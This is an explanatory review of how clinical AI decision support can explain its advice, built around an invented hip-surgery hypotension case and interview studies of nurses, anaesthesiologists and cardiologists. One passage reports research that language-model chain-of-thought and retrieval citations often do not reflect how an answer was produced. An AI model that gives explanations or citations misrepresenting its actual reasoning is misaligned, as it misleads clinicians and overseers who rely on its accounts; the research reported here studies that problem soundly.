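# Context-aware explanations for clinicians: relating AI advice to the patient, the procedure and the medical literature

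## Why a clinician needs more than a risk score

A clinical decision support system is software that gives clinicians predictions, alerts or recommendations about a particular patient. Many of these systems now use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to the records of past patients and then apply it to a new patient's data. The model's output is usually very short, often a single number or a line of text. A context-aware explanation relates that output to the patient's state, the task or procedure under way and relevant medical knowledge, so that a nurse, anaesthesiologist or other clinician can judge whether it is right for this patient.

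An AI tool may give a clinician a risk score, an alert or a written recommendation, and each calls for a different decision. A risk score is a probability. *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models* (Chari, Acharya and colleagues, 2023) uses a model that estimates the chance that someone newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes will develop chronic kidney disease within a year. If such a model is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.7 develop the disease in that time. The clinician still has to decide whether 0.7 is high enough to change the patient's care, and whether this patient resembles the others with that score.

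An alert is often just a score with a threshold. When the score passes the threshold, the system interrupts the clinician, who must quickly decide whether to act, look further or carry on. A written recommendation goes further by naming an action, which the clinician must weigh against the alternatives, including doing nothing for now.

### An invented case

The following case is invented for illustration. A 74-year-old with long-standing high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease takes an ACE inhibitor, a drug that lowers blood pressure by relaxing the blood vessels. Surgeons are repairing the patient's broken hip under general anaesthesia. Partway through, a system connected to the monitors estimates a 0.7 probability of low blood pressure within the next ten minutes. It displays an alert with a line of text recommending a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing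 the blood vessels. The blood pressure reading on the monitor has fallen slightly but is still in the normal range.

The anaesthesiologist has a score, an alert and a recommendation, and perhaps a minute to deal with them. They can accept the advice and give an elderly patient with poor kidneys a drug that has its own risks, for a problem that has not happened yet, or reject it and risk a fall in blood pressure.

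### Two questions

The anaesthesiologist can ask why the model produced this output and whether the output is right for this patient. These questions call for different evidence.

The usual explanation for a model's output is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input moved the output for one patient. In the hip case, it might be a bar chart with the downward trend in pressure as the longest bar, followed by age and then the ACE inhibitor. SHAP, a leading method, calculates these scores using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, liken this to working out each friend's contribution to a shared bill. Another method, LIME, fits a simple linear model that agrees with the complex one around a single case. Babic and colleagues point out that a straight line can touch a curve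 at one point but cannot follow it everywhere, so the weights that explain one patient's result may not hold for the next. In their view, both methods approximate the model after the fact and leave its internal workings hidden.

A clinician has to look outside the model to find out whether its output is right. Designers of medical software have long known this. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, traces the distinction between explaining a result and justifying it from background knowledge to XPLAIN, a program that Swartout described in 1983. The designers of a chest X-ray tool in *CheXplain* (2020) set out to show physicians how the AI got from pixels to findings, but working with physicians on the design led to different ideas about justifying the result from external sources. The designers suggested more explanation for radiologists, who analyse the images,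 and more justification for the referring physicians who use the results.

Babic and colleagues ground the distinction in the philosophical difference between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is whatever moved someone to act, good or bad. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act. They use the analogy of an appeal court, where the appeal judge reviews only whether the trial judge's stated reasons hold up. The appeal judge does not try to find out what really drove the trial judge, who may, as a former prosecutor, lean towards the police. Medicine works like this more often than one might think. Paracetamol has been widely used for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) makes the same point about aspirin and statins, which physicians prescribed on the basis of clinical trials before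 anyone could explain how they helped.

An attribution can correctly show why a model made a prediction even when the prediction is wrong. If someone lowers the operating table during the hip repair, the sensor on the patient's arterial line, a thin tube in an artery through which the monitor measures pressure continuously, will sit too high relative to the heart and read low. An attribution that ranks the falling reading first would be faithful, since the reading drove the prediction. The prediction would still be wrong, because the patient's real pressure has not changed. The attribution has some use, since it shows the anaesthesiologist which reading to check. But she can't learn from the model's arithmetic whether that reading is accurate. For that, she has to look at the sensor or take a second measurement with an arm cuff.

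Full transparency would not be enough for a clinician either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, readable algorithm for allocating donor organs that is fair in every respect except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone who understood it would trust it less. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes a system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from a photograph of the retina and highlights the features behind the diagnosis. Even if those features look relevant, they give a physician who disagrees with the diagnosis little reason to change her mind.

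If trials show that patients do better when clinicians use a system, a hospital probably needs neither kind of explanation to decide whether to buy it. Trial results are less useful to a clinician deciding how to treat a particular patient. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) describes Alice, who has advanced cancer and months to live and wants to reach her granddaughter's birth in six months. An algorithm with a better average record than physicians recommends palliative care, but her physician would have chosen chemotherapy. He cannot tell from the algorithm's average record whether its recommendation reflects a forecast that chemotherapy would not get her to the birth, or a trade-off between comfort and survival that she would reject.

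A decision that is "right for this patient" must therefore fit both the evidence and the patient's values. Muralidharan and colleagues make the physician responsible for checking it against the evidence, both general and specific to the case, and the patient responsible for checking it against her own values. They also hold that the physician owes the patient an explanation of why the decision fits, and that saying "trust me" is not enough, even when the physician is right. A patient under general anaesthesia cannot take part in this discussion, so in the hip case it has to happen before the operation.

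### Written reasons and citations

The line of text recommending a vasopressor might come from a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate a passage piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Such models can also write out reasons for their advice. Many generate a "chain of thought", intermediate text that comes before the final answer and often improves it. Because it reads like a colleague thinking aloud, a clinician can easily mistake it for an answer to both questions.

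Written reasoning may answer neither question. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) note in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that studies show this text does not always reflect the process that produced the output, and that an explanation that did reflect it could still be a faithful account of a wrong output. They conclude that developers should stop offering such reasons to users. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* defends after-the-fact explanations in general, arguing that human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached their judgements, and people rely on them anyway. It cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with highlighted image regions than with the bare AI output. But a radiologist can inspect highlighted regions on an X-ray for herself,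 and she cannot check fluent paragraphs in quite the same way, so the result gives little support to written reasoning.

Readers can check a language model's citations, but a citation can be correct even when the model got its answer from somewhere else. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model first fetches documents and then uses them to write an answer with references. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital. The model may answer "Berlin" from its training, then find a document that says the same and cite it. This citation looks exactly like one to a document the model actually used. The paper calls this post-rationalization, and in its experiment up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model had not relied on the cited document.

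Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with an added control. They copied four words of a model's own answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker and cited the article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set drawn from the web. These were small models answering general questions, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a hospital system. It is still worrying that a few matching words could be enough to attract a citation.

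If the recommendation cites a guideline passage that supports the advice and fits the patient, the anaesthesiologist has a good reason to give the drug, regardless of how the model arrived at its advice. But she cannot conclude that the passage produced the advice. The model might have recommended the same drug even if the guideline had contained an exception for patients with kidney disease.

### Guidelines and the strength of evidence

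A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations for care that a professional or public body issues after reviewing the evidence. The American Diabetes Association, for example, publishes new Standards of Medical Care every year. *Leveraging Clinical Context for User-Centered Explainability* (Chari, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) describes how each recommendation in the Standards is graded by the quality of its evidence. A recommendation based on a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, ranks above one based on expert opinion alone. These rankings are called levels of evidence.

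A high evidence grade means that researchers are fairly sure of what happens in the groups they studied. Applicability is the separate question of whether a particular patient belongs to such a group. A large, careful trial of a vasopressor would get a high grade, but it might have excluded everyone with kidney disease. *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study based on interviews with physicians, notes that guidelines "are not perfectly prescriptive" and that physicians also depart from them because of a patient's beliefs, values or circumstances.

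*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) proposes a format for written recommendations that shows how the system gets from a medical rule to advice for a particular patient. In a care plan, the system first lists the patient evidence (the patient has condition x), then the medical rule (for patients with x, clinicians should consider y), then a decision on whether the rule applies here, and finally the advice. It keeps unsupported items in the plan but marks them for review. The single line on the anaesthesiologist's screen gives only the advice. If she could see the earlier steps, she could reject the advice because of a specific step. For example, she might accept the rule but deny that it applies to a patient whose pressure is still normal.

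### What a contextual explanation contains

Chari and colleagues (the 2023 paper) define a contextual explanation as one that contains context, meaning information that characterises the situation of an entity. An entity is any person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. This is very broad, and they narrow it by naming three things that need context:

- the patient, whose history and measurements the explanation connects to the treatments that guidelines typically recommend for such patients;
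- the prediction, which it connects to the decisions the prediction should affect;
- the factors behind the prediction, which it connects to their medical significance.

Clinicians' questions about a risk score show why the number alone is not enough. Chari and colleagues give examples such as "What other conditions does this patient have that might impact this decision?" and "Why are you telling me that this risk is important?" The answers come largely from authoritative sources that the prediction model did not use. The diabetes setting involves no operation in progress, but in the hip case the patient's situation also includes the procedure, because what the surgeon did two minutes ago may matter more than ten years of records.

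Usage of the term varies. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) classifies fifteen types of explanation. It defines a contextual explanation as one that covers information beyond the explicit inputs and output, about the user, the situation or the wider environment, "that affected the computation". Read strictly, this definition concerns why the model produced its output, whereas the 2023 version mostly helps to judge whether the output is right. The classification has separate types for scientific explanations, which refer to studies, trace-based explanations, which list the steps the system took, and contrastive explanations, which explain why the system recommended one option over another. A context-aware explanation in a hospital may well draw on all of these.

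### Accepting or rejecting the advice

The goal of explaining AI advice is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Suppose the blood pressure system is right nine times out of ten. An anaesthesiologist who accepts everything over-relies in one case out of ten, and one who ignores everything under-relies in the other nine. An explanation is useful only if it helps her reject the wrong advice without also rejecting much of the correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* similarly requires that explainability help people see when to accept, question or disregard a recommendation.

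An explanation can also mislead. Lack and colleagues mention a study in which participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts, and some concluded that the model must have information they lacked. According to *It's still 100% on me*, physicians who cannot reconcile a tool's framework with their own training may rely on the tool too much or too little.

To accept or reject the vasopressor for good reasons, the anaesthesiologist would need to know roughly the following:

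- What the system counts as low blood pressure, and whether that cut-off makes sense for someone whose usual pressure is high.
- Whether scores of 0.7 have proved accurate in patients like this one: elderly, with kidney disease, on an ACE inhibitor, under general anaesthesia.
- Which inputs drove the prediction, and whether those readings are true.
- What the model had no data on. This could be the time of the last ACE inhibitor dose, blood loss that the surgeon has only just noticed, or a change in the anaesthetic a minute ago.
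- Why the pressure would fall. A vasopressor is a poor substitute for replacing lost blood.
- Which vasopressor and what dose the system has in mind, and how the drug compares with giving fluid, reducing the anaesthetic or waiting.
- Which guideline or studies support treating before the pressure has dropped, how strong that evidence is, and whether the cited passage actually contains it.
- How bad each mistake would be for this patient, an unnecessary drug or several minutes of low pressure.

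The attribution chart helps with the third item and may give a clue to the fifth. She could settle several of the others before the operation starts, including the cut-off, the system's record in similar patients and the guideline evidence. The readings, the bleeding and the depth of anaesthesia change from minute to minute, so she needs answers about those while the alert is still on the screen.

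## What nurses, anaesthesiologists and other staff ask for

The anaesthesiologist's questions about the vasopressor alert are guesses at what someone in her position would want to know. Researchers have asked clinicians directly what an explanation should contain, mostly in interviews with seven to 16 people. At least five of them were anaesthetists in training, but they talked about intensive care, not about an alert during an operation.

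### The patient in the bed

Staff in intensive care want an explanation to start from the patient. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports two group interviews of about 35 minutes each with three resident doctors and four nurses from a teaching hospital in Bristol. Much of the discussion was about when a patient is well enough to leave intensive care. One nurse said that a blood pressure of 120/80 is normal in general but quite abnormal for certain patients. The hip patient, whose usual pressure is high, may well be one of them. Another nurse said that staff hesitate to discharge a patient who has already come back from the ward three or four times, even when the numbers look right. A doctor described going through the charts and adding up problems organ by organ, and suggested that the system could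 flag, for example, that problems with the brain and circulation are keeping a patient in intensive care.

Staff also rely on things that no monitor records. One doctor said that you have to stand at the end of the bed and look at the patient. Someone with delirium can have acceptable readings and still need constant attention to stay safe. Clark and colleagues recommend showing explanations alongside such observations, the patient's history and the availability of beds. This is difficult because someone has to write the observations down first. A simpler option would be a line on the screen listing the information the model lacks.

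For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care units for 45 to 60 minutes each and heard similar requests. Nine of the 14 wanted the patient's history and other illnesses. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as the trend in a vital sign, instead of routine facts such as length of stay. A senior nurse explained that everyone already knows a longer stay brings more complications. An attribution that ranks length of stay first may be faithful to the model without helping her decide what to do.

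Outside intensive care, the relevant context may be social rather than medical. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a prototype to 16 staff who care for people with HIV in South Carolina, including physicians, nurse practitioners, pharmacists, social workers and a case manager. The prototype displayed the risk that treatment would stop suppressing the virus, with a LIME chart of the factors behind that risk. Doctors and nurse practitioners looked first for the amount of virus in the blood and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks. But participants across roles also wanted to know about housing, money and family support. Patients without an address have nowhere to receive medicine, and patients worried about the bill may miss appointments.

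Participants also wanted dates. The prototype numbered the visits instead of dating them, and one participant asked when the system had last updated a note about injection drug use. Outdated information can mislead as badly as incorrect information, especially if staff don't ask about it at every visit.

### When the reasons disagree

Two attribution methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. Rahman and colleagues wanted to know whether this bothers clinicians. They used a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's early warning system. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that triggered the alarm, but none of the three main factors from the other method did. For another patient, both methods identified the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

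Most participants did not mind much. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alarm seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff have to find out what is going on anyway. Three said that different reasons can lead to the same decision, and 12 saw the explanation as a prompt to review the patient, to be weighed with everything else they knew. However, three participants thought that ambiguous factors would confuse people, and a senior doctor said they might be less certain with out-of-context information than with none.

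This tolerance makes sense when the alert is only a prompt to check on the patient. A visit to the bedside takes a few minutes, and the nurse will examine the patient whatever the chart shows. In the hip case, the reason matters much more. If the pressure is about to fall because the patient is bleeding, a vasopressor may hide the problem for a while, so an alert with a correct prediction and a wrong reason could lead to the wrong treatment.

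The researchers also chose cases in which every alert was correct, to see whether clinicians would reject good predictions because of bad explanations. Nobody had to use an explanation to catch a false alarm, so we can't learn from the interviews how clinicians react when an odd reason is the only visible sign of a bad prediction.

### Charts, what-ifs and rules

Clinicians who compare several kinds of explanation tend to like the one they can read fastest. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 people in Germany who look after patients with heart disease. Twelve were cardiologists, two were heart failure nurses and one was an internist who specialised in blood diseases and cancer, so these are mainly cardiologists' views. The participants looked at a prototype that estimates the risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure,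 from seven laboratory values. They all saw the same patient and the same prediction, with three explanations:

- a SHAP bar chart of the laboratory values;
- a table of counterfactuals, meaning small changes in the values that would have changed the prediction;
- an Anchors rule, which states conditions under which the model makes this prediction. Here it used two values and gave a risk somewhere between 67% and 100%.

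Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first. Ten ranked Anchors last, though two ranked it first. The cardiologists liked SHAP's bars because they could read them at a glance, and many complained that they learned nothing new from the Anchors rule. Some thought the rule could still be useful in a discharge letter or to a doctor working outside their own field.

All three explanations concern the model, but several of the participants' requests were for information to check the prediction against. They wanted normal ranges on the chart, to see at once whether a value was high, and they wanted to see changes over time. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% was not very informative, but that they would call the patient immediately after a tenfold increase.

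Participants often misread the explanations. Seven were unsure what some part of the SHAP chart meant until the interviewer explained it. Six read the three rows of the counterfactual table as three points in time, although each row was a separate hypothetical. Someone who makes that mistake might think the patient is already getting better.

A deeper problem arises when clinicians use these explanations to choose a treatment. The counterfactual table showed that the predicted risk would fall if the patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, were higher. A cardiologist warned that this might prompt somebody to give a blood transfusion, which would be the wrong step. The table shows only how the model's prediction changes with the haemoglobin value, not what would happen to the patient if a doctor raised it.

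The HIV staff had the same difficulty with attributions. One prescriber told Wu and colleagues that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, they would fix that first. Arranging transport may be an excellent idea, but the percentage applies to the model's estimate, and the real risk might fall by much more or much less. Another participant wanted the system to suggest an intervention, because a risk score alone only repeated what the viral load already showed. That request is reasonable, but meeting it takes evidence about treatments, which a LIME chart doesn't provide.

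Clinicians may also distrust a chart because it is simple. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands from fields including general practice, surgery and radiology. They suggest that attribution scores, which people praise for their simplicity, can be hard to believe for that same reason. A cardiologist may likewise doubt a rule that reduces a patient to two laboratory values.

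### The patients behind the model

Clinicians also want to know whose records developers used to train an AI system. Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight Dutch hospital clinicians (from internal medicine, oncology, gastroenterology, cardiology and radiology) and eight people who develop or implement AI for health care. Most people in both groups said that clinicians should be able to compare their patient with the patients in the training data. They wanted to know where those patients came from, how many there were and whom the developers had left out. One clinician described a model that does not apply to pregnant patients or to people with a body mass index over 30, a restriction that is easy to forget in a busy clinic.

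These questions are about applicability, and explanations of individual predictions don't answer them. A SHAP chart for the hip patient would look just as clear if the developers had trained the model only on healthy 30-year-olds.

The clinicians found the usual measures of accuracy hard to use. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. One clinician objected that a model with an AUC of 0.88 may still be a poor one if it strikes the wrong balance between sensitivity and specificity for the task. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model catches, and specificity is the share of unaffected patients that it correctly does not flag. For the blood pressure alert, the anaesthesiologist would care about how many falls in pressure it misses and how many false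 alarms it raises, and she can't get either number from the AUC.

Mingels also showed all the participants three ways of documenting the same model. A Model Card is a short record written by developers, largely for other developers. Model Facts is a sheet for clinicians, modelled on the boxes that summarise a drug's benefits and risks. TRIPOD-AI is a checklist for journal articles about prediction models. The participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least. They thought none of the three was enough, since Model Facts left out much of the information about the training data that they had just asked for.

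The AI experts and the clinicians differed over what should happen when someone uses a model on the wrong kind of patient. Several of the AI experts would have the software block the prediction or show a pop-up warning. Clinicians were divided. Some expected colleagues to dismiss the pop-ups, and one argued that the clinician should decide, because a 72-year-old may be much fitter than their age suggests. That argument is reasonable, but it assumes the clinician knows why the model has an age limit. If the developers had no data on people over 70, the model hasn't been tested on 72-year-olds, even fit ones.

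References drew little enthusiasm. One clinician expected that people would not look at them much because time is limited. If so, most readers will trust a citation under a recommendation without checking it, and someone else will have to check that it supports the advice.

### A two-level screen for ventilator settings

Almost all of these groups asked for layered explanations, with a short summary first and more detail for those who want it. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) presents a screen designed this way, which was shown to physicians and nurses. The planned system recommends ventilator settings, such as the volume of each breath and the number of breaths per minute. It would run on a tablet next to the patient's ventilation monitor.

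In an earlier questionnaire, future users had looked at 17 kinds of explanation. The designers kept the five that they preferred. Two of these appear on the main screen beside the recommendation and make up level 1:

- The outlier warning tells the user that an input is highly unusual. It shows a yellow triangle and names the measurement and its value.
- The output certainty shows how confident the system is in its recommendation, as a traffic light, a percentage and a verbal label.

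A button opens level 2, which repeats this information, adds the certainty for each recommended setting and has tabs for three further explanations:

- Available input lists which measurements the system had when it made the recommendation. The designers drew one version with ticks and crosses, another that adds the values, and a third that also shows when someone took each measurement and highlights old ones.
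- Parameter importance is a feature attribution under a friendlier name. The versions were a bar chart of the top seven inputs, a chart of all inputs, and a colour-coded history of how the importance changed from one recommendation to the next.
- The rule-based explanation approximates the system's reasoning with an "if-then" sentence or a decision tree.

The simplest item here may be the most useful for judging whether advice is right. In the hip case, an outlier warning might have alerted the anaesthesiologist to the badly placed pressure sensor, provided that the false reading was unusual enough to trigger it. A list of available inputs would show her that the system had no information about the last dose of the ACE inhibitor. The certainty percentage is harder to interpret because a model can give a high percentage based on a false reading, so clinicians should keep checking even after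 a green light.

Four resident physicians and four intensive care nurses from a German university hospital tried the design in separate group sessions. They answered questions about what the screens meant and chose between versions. They then individually rated how easy each level 2 explanation was to understand, how well it suited everyday work and how attractive it was.

Both groups valued level 1 but wanted different things from it. The physicians suggested the name "input warning", since a clinician might take "outlier" to mean an abnormal result in a sick patient. They also wanted the screen to state when there was no warning, whereas the nurses preferred an empty space. The nurses also wanted to see the exact value behind a warning, mark the warning as seen and correct a wrong value by hand.

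The physicians and nurses differed more on level 2. For the available inputs, the physicians chose the most detailed version, although they insisted that physicians, not the system, should decide whether a value is out of date. They agreed or strongly agreed that the level 2 explanation was understandable, suitable and attractive. The nurses chose the version with only ticks and crosses, and most of them were neutral or negative about how understandable and suitable the explanation was, even though they had answered every question about its meaning correctly.

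Both groups chose the bar chart of seven inputs. The physicians mostly gave it top ratings, although one asked what consequences a reader should draw from it. The nurses mostly found it clear and attractive too, but tended to disagree that it suited their work and doubted they would use it.

All four physicians rated the rule-based explanation unsuitable, although three found it understandable and attractive. The fourth gave no answer on those two points. The physicians feared that a simple rule would give a false sense of security and that less experienced staff might learn unvalidated medical rules from it. Jung and colleagues then dropped it from the nurses' session, so the nurses' opinion of it is unknown.

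The physicians' ratings favoured detail and the nurses' favoured brevity, but the two groups differed in more than profession. The physicians were all anaesthesiology residents who had helped with earlier stages of the project and had done research on ventilation. The nurses were new to the project, had at least nine years' experience in intensive care and reported little or no experience with AI decision support. They also got a longer introduction and a slightly revised design. Any of these differences might explain the ratings as well as profession does. Jung and colleagues suggest that the nurses' daily work may matter too, since nurses work at the bedside and adjust things quickly, but the study did not measure this.

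### Roles, tasks and time

The table shows what different staff might need. D (data) marks a cell based on what participants in at least one of these studies said or what the researchers recorded. I (inference) marks a cell inferred from the nature of the job. No study in this group lists a nurse anaesthetist or a perfusionist, the specialist who runs the heart-lung machine during cardiac surgery, so the perfusionist's row is entirely inference. The row for an anaesthesiologist during an operation is also entirely inference.

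| Role | Decision | Time available | Patient information | Procedure information | Outside reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care nurse | Whether to check a patient or change ventilator settings (D) | Minutes (I) | Trends, history, the exact value behind a warning (D) | Recent changes to the ventilator or drugs (I) | Unit protocol (I) |
| Intensive care physician | Whom to see first, ventilator settings, discharge (D) | Minutes to hours (I) | Trends, problems by organ, dated inputs (D) | Recent changes to the ventilator or drugs (I) | Proof that the tool works in a similar hospital (D) |
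| Cardiologist monitoring patients at home | Whether to call the patient or adjust treatment (D) | Short, with many patients to get through (D) | Laboratory values and how they have changed (D) | Usually none (I) | Normal ranges (D) |
| Hospital specialist choosing a treatment | Whether the model applies to this patient (D) | One consultation (I) | Features to compare with the training data (D) | Treatments already given (I) | Training population and accuracy (D) |
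| HIV physician or nurse practitioner | Whether to change treatment or remove an obstacle to it (D) | One clinic visit (I) | Viral load, CD4 count, housing, insurance (D) | Usually none (I) | Treatment guideline (I) |
| HIV social worker or case manager | How to coordinate care and support (D) | Days (I) | Housing, money, family support (D) | Usually none (I) | Rules for insurance and benefits (I) |
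| Anaesthesiologist during an operation | Whether to treat now or wait (I) | A minute or so (I) | Usual blood pressure, kidney disease, medicines (I) | Blood loss, depth of anaesthesia, what the surgeon is doing (I) | Guideline on blood pressure in surgery (I) |
| Perfusionist | Whether to change the flow of the pump (I) | Seconds to minutes (I) | Blood gases, body size, temperature (I) | Stage of the operation (I) | Heart-lung machine protocol (I) |

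The column for procedure information is empty. Participants talked at length about the patient but said almost nothing about the procedure under way. Rahman and colleagues come closest, suggesting that a system could show what caused a change in a vital sign, such as a drug or the patient's movement. The gap probably reflects the questions asked and the settings studied, since a cardiologist reading laboratory results, unlike an anaesthesiologist, has no procedure under way.

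The evidence on time is nearly as limited. Many participants said they were busy, but nobody timed them reading an explanation. In Bristol, a doctor told Clark and colleagues that anything requiring several clicks would be a distraction. A cardiologist rejected the counterfactual table because physicians need to decide quickly. A second level of explanation that opens with a tap may work on a ward round but not for someone who has both hands on a patient's airway.

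### When staff want no explanation

The Australian participants saw little need for an explanation in simple decisions such as allocating a bed, ordering a routine blood test or giving pain relief. A paediatric nurse contrasted moving a patient to another bed with diagnosing pneumonia, which a clinician can confuse with chronic lung disease. Six of the 14 said the need depends on how complex the patient or the decision is.

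Others want an explanation only when they disagree with the system. One participant in the HIV study would open the explanation if the AI rated a patient high-risk but the participant's own estimate was moderate or low. If the two matched, the participant would see no reason to click. Reading explanations only after a disagreement saves time, and a surprising result deserves a second look.

It also leaves a dangerous gap when the clinician and the model agree because both rely on the same false reading. With the badly placed sensor in the hip case, the anaesthesiologist would agree with the model, so she would never open the panel that might have made her check the sensor. A system that explains itself only on request needs some other way to show that its inputs look wrong. Jung and colleagues similarly advise designers not to put potentially necessary information only in level 2, because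 the nurses in their study did not expect to use it.

Some clinicians do not want AI advice for certain tasks. A senior doctor in the Australian study would trust a system to list the patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose. In Bristol, a resident doctor was uncomfortable with a system recommending an action and preferred to see the data and decide. Participants there thought that people would accept a list of options more readily than an instruction, but the resident noted that showing three options may stop someone from thinking of a fourth.

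### Seniority

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help novices most and matter less as users gain expertise and get used to a tool. The interviews give this only modest support. Only two of the 14 participants mentioned experience as affecting the need for an explanation, and the paper's example is a senior nurse's remark about junior colleagues. Half the participants had more than 20 years' experience, and just three had less than ten.

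Five participants linked age or experience to trust. The same senior nurse thought that younger clinicians were less frightened of AI and perhaps more accepting of it. If both of her impressions are right, the people who most need an explanation may be the least inclined to question the advice, which would be a reason to give them an explanation whether or not they ask.

The other studies do not settle the question. In the German ventilator study, experienced nurses wanted less detail than resident physicians, but the two groups differed in profession as well as seniority. A cardiologist with 36 years in practice said, in contrast, that experienced cardiologists prefer a broad set of data to two values. Clark and colleagues interviewed no consultants, the most senior hospital doctors in Britain.

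The claim that people need explanations less over time is even harder to test in this way. Rahman and colleagues spoke to each person once, and none of the participants had used an AI-driven decision support system at work. Eleven of them said their trust would depend on repeated use and accurate predictions, which is plausible but is only a forecast of their own behaviour. A study would have to follow the same clinicians over months to find out whether they stop reading explanations, and whether they stop too soon.

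### Preferences and better decisions

No one in these studies used the system being discussed to help treat a patient. The ventilator screen had no working recommendation system behind it, the HIV prototype showed fixed risk levels, and the cardiologists judged a single prediction. Under these conditions, researchers can learn what clinicians like, but they can't measure how often an explanation leads clinicians to reject wrong advice.

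The samples are also small. Twelve of the 15 participants in the study by Haas and colleagues ranked SHAP first. Even if they were a random sample, the true share among all such clinicians could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. All four physicians rejected the rule-based explanation, but on the same assumption the true share could be as low as 40%. None of these samples was random, either. Mingels invited 26 clinicians, of whom eight took part and eight declined for lack of time, so a study like this is likely to miss the busiest clinicians.

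The main problem is that people may like an explanation for reasons unrelated to whether the advice is right, and a larger sample would not solve it. In the cardiovascular study, nine of the 15 participants spoke positively about what they could learn from the SHAP chart about the prediction's accuracy. Many participants were pleased that the chart matched what they already believed, but a plausible chart is weak evidence that the prediction is correct. The chart still has some use as a check, because an implausible one can sometimes reveal a bad prediction.

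In Australia, too, 12 of the 14 participants said that agreement with their own way of thinking builds trust. This helps if the clinician is right, but if the clinician and the model are both wrong, a familiar reason will increase trust in the wrong advice. Haas and colleagues cite an experiment in which heatmaps made radiologists more accurate overall but less likely to overrule the system when it was wrong. Jung and colleagues note that in intensive care, opinions of an explanation may not match its influence on decisions.

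Interviews are much better at finding flaws in a design. When six of 15 professionals mistake a table of hypotheticals for a patient's progress, the table needs a clearer label, whether or not they like it. Researchers would have to include false alarms in a study to learn whether the relabelled table helps cardiologists reject them.

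## Relating the output to the patient's condition and procedure

Computer advice that takes account of both the patient and the operation is more than 40 years old. In the early 1980s Perry Miller, at Yale University, built ATTENDING, a program that critiqued an anaesthetist's plan. The anaesthetist entered the patient's medical problems, the planned operation and the drugs and techniques they intended to use. The program then produced a few paragraphs on the plan's risks for that patient and on the alternatives. For the hip patient, such a program might warn that a full dose of the usual induction drug can lower blood pressure sharply in a 74-year-old on an ACE inhibitor, and suggest a smaller dose, given slowly.

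Miller wrote medical knowledge into the program by hand, so the reasons in a critique were the program's actual reasons. They were also medical arguments that the anaesthesiologist could check, so one text could help with both of their questions. But somebody had to write and update this knowledge, and the program dealt with a plan made in advance, not with a pressure that starts to fall during the procedure.

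Most systems that follow a patient minute by minute learn from past records, so their developers must work out the reasons for a prediction afterwards. They collect data about the patient and the procedure, calculate which inputs affected the prediction, group those inputs by clinical meaning, separate what staff can change from what they can't, and flag anything missing or unusual.

### Collecting the context

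Prescience, a system that predicts hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen) during surgery, gives an idea of how much there is to collect. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, describe how they built it from the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. The data include:

- the patient's age, sex, height, weight and ASA status, a grade for how ill someone is before anaesthesia;
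- the diagnosis, the type of operation, whether it is an emergency, and the times of stages such as induction, incision and closing;
- readings from the patient monitor and the ventilator;
- drugs, fluids and laboratory results, each with a time;
- notes written by staff.

The system turns all this into 3,905 numbers for each moment of the operation. A single reading doesn't show a trend, so Lundberg and colleagues calculate running averages in which older readings count for less. With a half-life of one minute, a reading from a minute ago counts half as much as the current one. They use half-lives of six seconds, one minute and five minutes. If the six-second average of a patient's blood pressure is well below the five-minute average, the pressure is falling. They treat drug doses similarly, with half-lives of five minutes and an hour, and also include the time since the last entry.

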